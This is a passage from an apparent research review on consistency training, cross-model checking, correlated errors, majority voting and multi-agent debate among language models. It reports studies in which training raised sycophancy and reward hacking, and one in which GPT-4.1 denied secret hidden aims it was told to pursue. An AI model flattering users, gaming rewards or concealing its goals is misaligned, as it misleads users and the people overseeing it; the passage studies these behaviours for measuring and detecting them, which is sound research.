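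Selection and revision seem to matter more for sycophancy. Four of the first five methods increased it by 4.2 to 7.8 points, while the control barely changed it, but only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison. Sycophancy also rose in 18 of 20 runs when a separate reward model selected the answers, a common step in commercial training, although the average increase was 1.5 points.

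Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses erratic flaws and strengthens regular ones. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. This would match the earlier finding that scattered errors cancel out while errors that follow a single rule persist. In the largest models, however, with 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Larger models may exploit loopholes more systematically, but Africa and Mani did not test this directly.

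The increase in sycophancy may also be smaller in models already trained to follow instructions. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the version trained only to predict text, compared with an average change of −0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions.

### Training a model to admit its errors

Consistency training is usually meant to prevent conflicting answers. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) instead trained GPT-4.1 to report its errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. A follow-up message then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. Because the training covered the initial answers as well as the follow-up replies, GPT-4.1 also learned to give false answers.

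The trained model gave false answers to 39% of 400 new questions of the same type. When asked whether a given answer was true, it was right 96% of the time, so a user who asked would learn of most errors. The model had judged these easy answers with 99% accuracy before the training, so the training did not improve its judgement.

The honesty did carry over to very different questions. Li and colleagues gave each model tasks with a second, hidden aim and told it to keep that aim secret. When they asked directly whether it had a hidden aim, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it, while the trained model almost always admitted it and almost never reported one that did not exist. The F1 score for detecting a hidden aim rose from 0 to 0.98.

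Some of this effect may come from the model becoming less obedient, since admitting the aim broke the instruction to keep it secret. In a separate test, the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience probably contributed but was not the main cause. Although the training changed what the model reported, the model still pursued the hidden aims as successfully as before.

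Most of the carry-over disappeared when the model learned only to admit false answers that the researchers had written for it, and not to produce them. It partly returned when a prompt told the model to answer falsely, which made the errors more like its own. Developers could avoid releasing a model that gives false answers by using the trained version only to examine another model's transcripts. This worked less well, but still much better than questioning the original GPT-4.1.

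Li and colleagues then used difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 reliably gave the same wrong answer. Most of the carry-over disappeared when they trained the model to correctly call those answers false, and much of it returned when they trained the model to call them true, as it apparently believed. The training therefore carried over mainly as a tendency to report what the model itself takes to be true. This tendency could help a model retract an error that it already recognises, but it gives the model no way to find an error that it believes.

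## When separate models agree or disagree

A second model may answer correctly where the first is wrong, so comparing their answers can expose an error that the first model repeats every time. If the answers conflict and both models mean the same thing, at least one answer must be false, although the conflict is not a self-contradiction. Agreement is harder to interpret because both models may be correct or may have made the same mistake.

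### Measuring a second model's surprise

A second model can cross-examine the first, as in the method of Cohen and colleagues, but it can also check an answer without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model, the verifier, read a question together with the first model's answer. A program records the probability that the verifier gives to each piece of the answer and combines these probabilities into the cross-model perplexity:

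CMP = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)]),

where a₁ to aₙ are the pieces of the answer and p is the verifier's probability for each one, given the question and the pieces before it. If the verifier gives two pieces probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the perplexity is 1 / 0.1 = 10. If it gives both 0.5, the perplexity is only 2. A higher value means that the answer surprised the verifier more. For example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B, which read the answer, gave "1942" a low probability. The correct year is 1941.

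The method is meant to catch confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty cannot reveal. Gorbett and Jana compared it with the entropy of the first model's probabilities, which is high when the model spreads them over many possible next words. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy, and it did better in 12 of 15 pairs of models. But in about 27% of comparisons, a right answer had higher perplexity under the verifier than a wrong one.

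The advantage did not hold for every task. The table gives the AUROC for several models whose answers Qwen2.5-7B read. The TriviaQA questions came with a supporting text.

| Test | Model that answered | Its own entropy | Cross-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo-7B | 0.503 | **0.896** |
| MMLU | Llama-1B | 0.654 | **0.786** |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | **0.859** | 0.772 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-1B | **0.804** | 0.688 |
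| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | **0.847** | 0.42 |

In the last row, Mistral's right answers were on average more surprising to Qwen than its wrong ones. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal fails when the verifier has similar knowledge gaps to the model it is checking.

All seven models in the study were small, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, and the verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the verifier being more accurate. On MMLU, however, the size of the accuracy gap hardly mattered, and the best results came from models of similar size but different families. This suggests their different training helped.

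Having the verifier answer the question itself can work much better than cross-model perplexity, but it takes more computation. On GSM8K's school maths problems, checking whether the two models' final answers matched gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.62 for cross-model perplexity. Asking the verifier directly whether an answer was right was barely better than chance on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.52.

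### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model cannot expose an error that it also makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, the share that both accept is

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

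where ρ is the error correlation. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the other term is the extra overlap from errors that tend to coincide.

Suppose the weaker model accepts 10% of false claims and the better one 5%. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, that rate rises to 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2.5%. It cannot exceed 5%, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims. The table shows the corresponding counts for 1,000 false claims.

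| Error correlation | Both models accept | Only the weaker model accepts | Only the better model accepts | Share of the better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | about 50% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The individual error rates are the same in every row, so two models' accuracy alone does not show how useful one is as a check on the other.

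A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the models disagree about 100 of these false claims, and the weaker model is wrong about 75 of them. Someone who always sided with the better model would be right three times out of four, but would accept that model's 25 errors. Settling each disagreement requires other evidence, such as a source.

### Why more votes may add little

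A majority vote among several models seems to solve this problem. The usual argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For instance, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, note that such results are also used to argue for democracy.

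Voters are independent here if, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one is wrong makes it no more likely that another is. Accurate voters can be independent and still agree often, because they are often right.

Voters who rely on the same evidence are usually not independent. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that independence requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that all the jurors saw. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not correct the error. Language models trained on much the same text are in a similar position.

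Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no single notion of probability supports both competence and independence. On a particular question, voters might err independently, but we can't assume they are competent, because the question may mislead most people. Across a random selection of questions, competence is more plausible, but errors are no longer independent, because misleading questions make many voters wrong together.

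In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far language models fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed natural language inference, the task that many contradiction detectors rely on. Each sentence pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

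k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

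All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors were independent, the expected error rate would be about 0.02%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than split ones. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

The judges also tended to raise the same false alarms. When all nine were wrong about a pair, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although people had given that label to only 16.5% of the pairs. Asking several models to confirm a detected contradiction may therefore filter out few false alarms.

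Some of these errors are debatable. Kohli drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, so a "wrong" label may be a reasonable minority reading. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two replies and has a fixed answer key.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

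Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana found a way to detect some shared errors from self-contradictions alone. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of claims. Exactly one claim in each pair was true, as with "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judged the two claims separately.

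| Both models' verdict on "smaller" | Both models' verdict on "larger" | Shared error? | Can a program tell without the answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes, because the claims cannot both be true |
| False | True | Yes | No |
| True | False | No | No |

If two models both accept both claims in a contradictory pair, they have accepted the same falsehood, even if we don't know which claim is false. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on the shared error rate. For example, suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true claim. The shared error rate is 10%, but a program without the answer key can confirm only 6%.

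The other four errors in this example are reversals, in which both models label the true claim false and the false claim true. Their answers are consistent, so a program that cannot check which number is larger cannot distinguish them from correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible from the verdicts alone without further assumptions. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair turns a correct agreement into a shared reversal without changing anything the program can detect.

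The bound captured a substantial part of the errors that two models shared. On questions about short passages (BoolQ), entailment between sentences (RTE) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), typically 8% to 37% of what both models accepted was false, depending on the test. Without labels, the bound showed that at least 2% to 11% was false. On simple statements of fact, such as comparisons of numbers, less than 3% was false.

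These figures correct for the models' tendency to answer Yes too often. Without the correction, the bound detected 71% to 98% of shared errors, depending on the test, because a model that answers Yes to almost everything constantly contradicts itself. With the correction, it detected 30% to 78%.

Gorbett and colleagues also replaced the models' written answers with probes that read their activations. With one type of probe, the average shared error rate fell from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those in the written answers, with an error correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25.

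But the probes' shared errors were harder to detect. The probes had learned from both claims in each pair, so they usually gave consistent answers. On BoolQ, RTE and IMDB, both probes reversed the pair in 23% to 73% of their shared errors. Training a language model to be consistent could also make its errors harder to detect. If the errors remain but no longer produce contradictions, the lower bound falls towards zero while the shared error rate stays the same.

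The bound also does not identify which jointly accepted claims are shared errors. Ranking the claims by the confidence of the less confident probe helped, with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77 depending on the type of probe. A detector trained to find shared errors reached 0.82 with one type of probe on the dataset it had learned from, but only about 0.64 on a new dataset. Reading both models' activations worked no better than reading those of the better model alone.

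The study tested models on fixed claims, with reasoning switched off. A model that checks text written by another model might share more of its errors or fewer. Only the simple factual statements were paired with exact negations, and the guarantee would not hold for a badly written pair in which both claims are true.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Choosing models from different families sounds like an easy way to make their errors more independent, but Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit.

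| Type of probe | Error correlation, same family → different families | Shared error rate, same family → different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 → 0.26 | 9.8% → 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 → 0.35 | 8.4% → 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both types of probe, but the shared error rate barely changed, rising slightly with one of them. This is because about half of the shared errors came from the product p₁p₂ in the formula, which depends only on how accurate the models are. The shared error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so measuring a particular pair is far more useful than knowing which companies made the two models.

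Correlated errors are also common in much larger collections of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied 71 models on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

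The comparison with random choice exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But shared errors harm a majority vote whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote failed to select a correct answer that at least one model had given.

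In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. All four were wrong on 172 of them. In about four fifths of these, they said a script had a feature it lacks, most often use in religion. Fukui attributes the pattern to the text that all the models learned from. However, the answer key is Fukui's own database, and whether a script counts as "used for religion" may depend on the definition.

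Some differences between models predict fewer shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when compressed together, since responses that share more patterns compress better. After correcting for length and how often each character occurred, they found that pairs of models that wrote more differently were less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the relationship was modest (partial correlation −0.22). Groups of five models chosen using this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. They gave only slightly more correct answers, so much of the improvement came from votes that ended without a majority.

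### High agreement within one model

Repeated answers from a single model are even less independent than answers from different models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's repeated answers is a usable measure of confidence. Students in a graduate course drew 50 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The questions included GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

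In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% overall, so high agreement was hardly a reason to trust them. Agreement was a better guide to accuracy for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. It reached 80% agreement less often, but its answers were then right 64% of the time, or 72% in a separate comparison in which it reasoned step by step.

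Part of GPT-4.1's agreement came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, the model's most common answer had the same content as before for only 56% of them. The model also chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever that option contained.

Models from different companies also often made the same confident errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected from how often each model chose each letter. Comparing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a similar result. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which was not statistically significant.

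Models newer than GPT-4.1 (2025) also repeat wrong answers, even when the answer options are reordered. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented each of 1,700 questions eight times with the options in different orders. GPT-6.1-sol chose the same answer all eight times on 80.9% of the questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong. For the other general-purpose models, between 17.8% and 21% of such repeated answers were wrong. These figures are lower than Ding's, but the questions differ, so they do not show that newer models are better calibrated.

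Sample agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding calculated that stopping once a clear majority had formed would cut the number of samples by 60% without making the final answers less accurate. This works because the program only has to predict what the majority answer will be, not whether it is right.

### When no model has the right answer

Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that a procedure that picks one of several models' answers cannot be right when all of them are wrong. If they are all wrong on a share β of questions, the procedure's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. With more than two models, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine β.

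The table shows two invented groups of three models, P, Q and R, that each answer four questions.

| | Group 1: models that are wrong | Group 2: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | None | P, Q and R |
| Question 2 | P and Q | P |
| Question 3 | P and R | Q |
| Question 4 | Q and R | R |
| At least one model is right | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The majority is right | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

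In both groups, every model is wrong on two of the four questions, and every pair of models is wrong together on one, exactly as chance would predict. The error correlation is therefore 0 for every pair. But a perfect procedure could answer all four questions correctly in group 1 and only three in group 2, while a majority vote does much better in group 2.

Chen tested 67 models and initially reported that all of them failed 17 of 330 maths problems. In September 2026, an update to the project's website, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), withdrew this finding. An audit had traced 16 of the 17 cases to grading faults, such as a reference answer that no response could match, and one to an answer that was cut off. The corrected number is 0 of 330. On 54 science questions without multiple-choice options, there was again no question that all the models got wrong.

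This is encouraging for large groups of models, but it is weaker evidence about a check by one other model. With 67 attempts, one model may be right by luck, and nobody knows in advance which one to believe. The audit also shows that when every model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. Ding likewise found GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, including one for which the key gave B and all four models answered D.

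### Disagreement that does not indicate an error

A program that flags every disagreement will also flag many correct answers. Common causes include:

- **Ambiguity.** Two models may interpret a vague word such as "biggest" differently, as the documents about universities did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Judgements about images can be just as open. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority* (2026), a model called Qwen3-VL labelled the emotions of people in videos. When its label differed from the one most annotators had chosen, it matched at least one annotator's choice 62% of the time, compared with 43% when the researchers shuffled the labels among similar videos. Some of its apparent errors were therefore probably plausible readings of an unclear expression.

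- **Different training dates.** Asked who the president of the United States is, a model with training data up to 2024 may answer Joe Biden, while one with data up to 2026 answers Donald Trump. Each answer was true when the data ended. If the older model is the checker, it will flag the newer model's answer even though that answer is up to date.

- **Different wording.** Cross-model perplexity depends on the exact words. A verifier that expects "the United Kingdom" may be surprised by "Britain", even if it would accept both as correct. Gorbett and Jana found that the verifier's general uncertainty at each word, which they also measured, is less sensitive to this.

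- **A weaker checker.** Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, its checker is wrong on 30%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, they will disagree on 320, and the checker will be the one that is wrong on 285 of these. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when one model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. It gave models that were more accurate than itself lower scores than they deserved, because it marked their answers wrong wherever it was mistaken. It also overrated less accurate models that made the same mistakes.

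- **A correct minority.** In the experiments of *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three model instances split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions. The one that disagreed was right on 175 of them, about a quarter, and on each of these a majority vote discards the correct answer.

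## What happens to disagreement when models discuss

In a debate, several agents (instances of the same model or of different models) read one another's answers and may then change their own. If all the agents are copies of one model, the debate confronts that model with its own conflicting answers, although the prompt presents them as the work of others.

### The procedure and its controls

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, proposed what became the standard procedure:

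1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the other answers.
2. A program shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent gives an updated answer.
4. After one or more rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program takes a majority vote.

Debate is meant to help models notice mistakes in each other's reasoning that they would miss in their own. Du and colleagues reported that debate did better than single-model methods on six tests of reasoning and factual accuracy. It also made the models less likely to state false facts they were unsure of.

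Debate between models includes a vote and repeated attempts, and either could raise accuracy without any discussion. Measuring the effect of discussion therefore requires two comparisons. The first is a vote on the agents' initial answers. The second is private reflection, in which each agent reconsiders its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. A gain can be attributed to discussion only if debate is more accurate than both.

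### How agreement can rise without better answers

Suppose three agents answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then discuss every question, and any agent in the minority adopts the majority's answer.

| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each agent | 70% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 78.4% | 78.4% |
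| Unanimous answers | 370 | 1,000 |
| Unanimous wrong answers | 27 | **216** |
| Effective number of independent voters | 3 | 1 |

Each agent has become more accurate, but the group's answers are the same as before, so the gain could be mistaken for successful correction. Unanimity has also become a much weaker sign that an answer is correct. Before the discussion, 7% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and the agents had split on 189 of the group's 216 wrong answers. Afterwards, 22% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and the agents agree on every wrong answer, so a split vote no longer helps to identify errors.

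The last row uses the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges. After the discussion, the three agents count as a single voter because they are always right or wrong together, so someone who knows one agent's final answer learns nothing more from the other two. A low number after a discussion does not make the final answer worse, since that answer may still reflect the earlier vote.

### Small gains in accuracy, more unanimous errors

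In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran both controls on three small open models. Three copies of a model answered questions about knowledge, moral judgement and harmful requests, then either debated or reflected privately for three rounds. The table covers multiple-choice questions that had an answer key and for which the program could read every copy's answer.

| Model | Majority vote right: first answers → after debate | All three wrong together: after reflection → after debate |
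|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% → 89.2% | 6.6% → 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% → 77.8% | 11.8% → 19.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | up 1.2 points | up 3.6 points |

Debate raised accuracy by at most about one percentage point over the first vote, and Llama's gain was not statistically significant. The comparison also favored debate, which used twelve responses per question while the first vote used three. When Batra and colleagues included questions with unreadable answers, the gain grew to about three points, but only because most of the unreadable answers came in the first round, where they counted as errors. Other reported gains from debate could have the same cause.

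Unanimous errors were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after private reflection. When the first majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving that wrong answer in 76% of Qwen's and Llama's debates, compared with 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

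Batra and colleagues also took agents that were about to change their answer and made them answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agent already gave its new answer, compared with 13% to 35% during private reflection. So when an agent changes its answer in a debate, much of its reasoning seems to justify a choice it had already made after reading the messages.

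Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, came close to testing confrontation directly. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each copy then answered 1,040 of the disputed questions again under three separate conditions.

| Condition | Accuracy of individual agents, disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote, all questions |
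|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Private reflection | 42.2% | **77.35%** |
| Other agents' answers shown | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Other agents' answers and reasoning shown | **45.9%** | **77.35%** |

Agents changed 37% of their answers during private reflection, so a study without this control would have credited many of these changes to discussion. Seeing the other agents' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than reflection did, but it did not improve the majority vote. Compared with reflection, discussion corrected 107 of the group's wrong answers, made 107 right answers wrong, and used 57% more tokens. The experiment covered one round of discussion among copies of a model that is now old.

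### One round can remove almost all disagreement

Different models can stop disagreeing as quickly as copies of one model. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether short programs were correct. The models first voted independently, then debated for three rounds. In each round, every model saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each.

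On the 291 programs that Shu could follow through all the rounds, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in the first round and to 99.3% by the third. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the panel was split on 16 of the 24 programs it got wrong. After the third round, it got 22 wrong and was unanimous on all of them.

Shu then repeated the first debate round with parts removed. The table covers the 280 programs on which every version of the round produced readable verdicts.

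| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no other verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

A second look alone produced about 80% of the increase. The real verdicts brought it to 91.5%, and the reasoning added the last 4.3 percentage points of unanimity, not accuracy. When judges in a slightly larger sample saw random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes they made were towards the random majority. Visible verdicts had little effect on how often judges changed their own, but strongly affected the direction of the changes.

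A second look may remove careless slips, which differ from judge to judge. It does not always do so. Batra and colleagues found that only about 36% of initially disputed questions ended in unanimity after twelve rounds of private reflection. Shu's programs were also easier than average, because a program dropped out whenever a judge's response was unreadable, and this happened far more often when the first vote had been close.

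The effect of arguments may be larger than 4.3 points. Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either another agent's answer alone or that agent's reasoning with the final answer line removed. The reasoning shifted Qwen's preference about twice as much. But reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the answer.

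When debate reduces disagreement among judges, a later check can become less able to change their verdict. Shu ran each program on a fifth of its tests and let the result replace one judge's vote. With seven votes, replacing one can change the majority only if the panel is split 4 to 3. Shu tried this for every judge on every program, for a total of 2,037 replacements. Before the debate, eight of them changed the verdict, each time from wrong to right. After the first round of debate none did, and from the second round on none could have, because no 4-to-3 votes remained.

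The eight changes concerned only two programs, so the benefit removed by the debate was small here. A check that can overrule the whole panel could still change a unanimous verdict, but the votes would no longer show which verdicts to check. When Shu let the test results overrule the panel after the debate, only one of the three reversals was right. Shu recommends running the check before any discussion or second look. Saving the first votes would also preserve the disagreement that signals where a check is needed.

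### What happens to a correct minority

Discussion could still be worthwhile if one agent with the right answer could persuade the others. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this with logic puzzles. Each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies), or a spy (who may do either). Teams of three or four agents had to work out every character's role from the characters' statements, discussing one character at a time.

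Agents that began in a wrong majority rarely reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6% of cases and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash in 34.4%. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. No kind of change was more strongly linked to solving the puzzle than correcting a wrong majority.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before and after two rounds of debate for ten teams of agents drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), accuracy fell for all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8 points. On exam questions (MMLU), it fell for seven, including a drop from 40% to 28% for a team of one Llama and two Mistrals. On school maths (GSM8K), it rose for six. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, as each run used only 100 questions. Overall, agents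 changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it.

Wynn and colleagues then tried to prevent these harmful changes by telling the agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for a correct answer. Harmful changes did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common. The incentive gave the agents no new way to tell which answer was right. Hao and colleagues had a similar result when they urged the most conformist agents to stay independent. Helpful changes became rarer along with harmful ones, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

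Debates among small models that grade other models' answers show the same weakness. In *SLMJury* (2026), Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava found that every debate they tested was less accurate than its strongest member working alone. This is a demanding standard for a mixed team, because people may not know beforehand which member is strongest. But teams made of copies of one model also lost at least 0.7 points. Laddha and colleagues limit the finding to their debate procedure and to right-or-wrong verdicts, which leave models little to discuss.

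Models can still disagree after a debate. In *Minority Sentinel*, three models from different companies often remained split two to one after two rounds. Each had a distinct role, such as an auditor who resists conformity. Since the dissenter was sometimes right, the paper tested ways to decide when to side with it. Having a language model read the whole debate and decide made the results worse. A small statistical classifier improved them, using features such as who had changed position and whether the dissenter offered new arguments. When it sided with the dissenter, it was right 81.2% of the time. That figure may be optimistic, because the researchers chose a separate decision threshold for each test to maximise the gain.

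### When discussion helps

An agent can adopt a right answer only if another agent offers one. Hao and colleagues found that in nearly half of the cases where an agent was wrong at first and kept its answer during private reflection, none of the other four agents was right. When at least one was, discussion did more good than harm. With reasoning shown, agents adopted a right answer in 40% of such cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 32%. These figures are adjusted for how many other agents agreed with them.

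The number of correct peer answers mattered more than whether any was correct. Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers with a known number of correct ones. Accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

The largest gains come from the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues report that the share of four-character puzzles solved rose from 17.3% on the first vote to 69.3% after debate, and the share of eight-character puzzles from 3.3% to 36.0%. On the four-character puzzles, the first vote did worse than the average agent, probably because voting on each role separately can combine parts of incompatible solutions. But the average agent also improved, from 35.3% to 77.1%, so the weak baseline does not explain the whole gain.

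Wu and colleagues did not compare discussion with private reflection, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from going through the puzzle again one character at a time. Discussion may well have contributed, because an agent can test a proposed role against the characters' statements, much as a model can check a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem. Teams of strong models did best, and mixing different strong models helped a little more. Teams of weak models gained almost nothing from a different order of discussion or a second pass. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, too, Qwen's gain over the first vote came from questions that require reasoning in an academic subject, where it gained about 15 points. On other kinds of question, debate brought no gain or a loss.

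Discussion can also lead a group to the right answer when a vote would produce the wrong one. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage about the question to one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared the debate with a vote among three separate answers from the same model, with the same number of answers influenced by the passage. They used passages that two other models had judged misleading, so the effects are probably larger than for an average false text.

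When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested. In a vote, the other agents outnumber the misinformed one, but in a debate it can persuade them. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it dissented more often.

With two or three misinformed agents, the result reversed for GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. Debate beat the vote by up to 24 points, or up to 29 when the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. Debate also helped Llama 3.3 on moral questions, and on factual questions when all three agents had read the passage, but on commonsense questions it was about 7 points worse than the vote. Agents did not always accept the false passage, which probably explains how even a fully misinformed group could recover some right answers. Still, debates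 in which every agent had read the passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read it.

People who run such a system seldom know how many agents have read something false, so they cannot tell whether to use a vote or a debate. Becker and colleagues found a precaution that works without this knowledge, which is to add a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended in a vote, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true.
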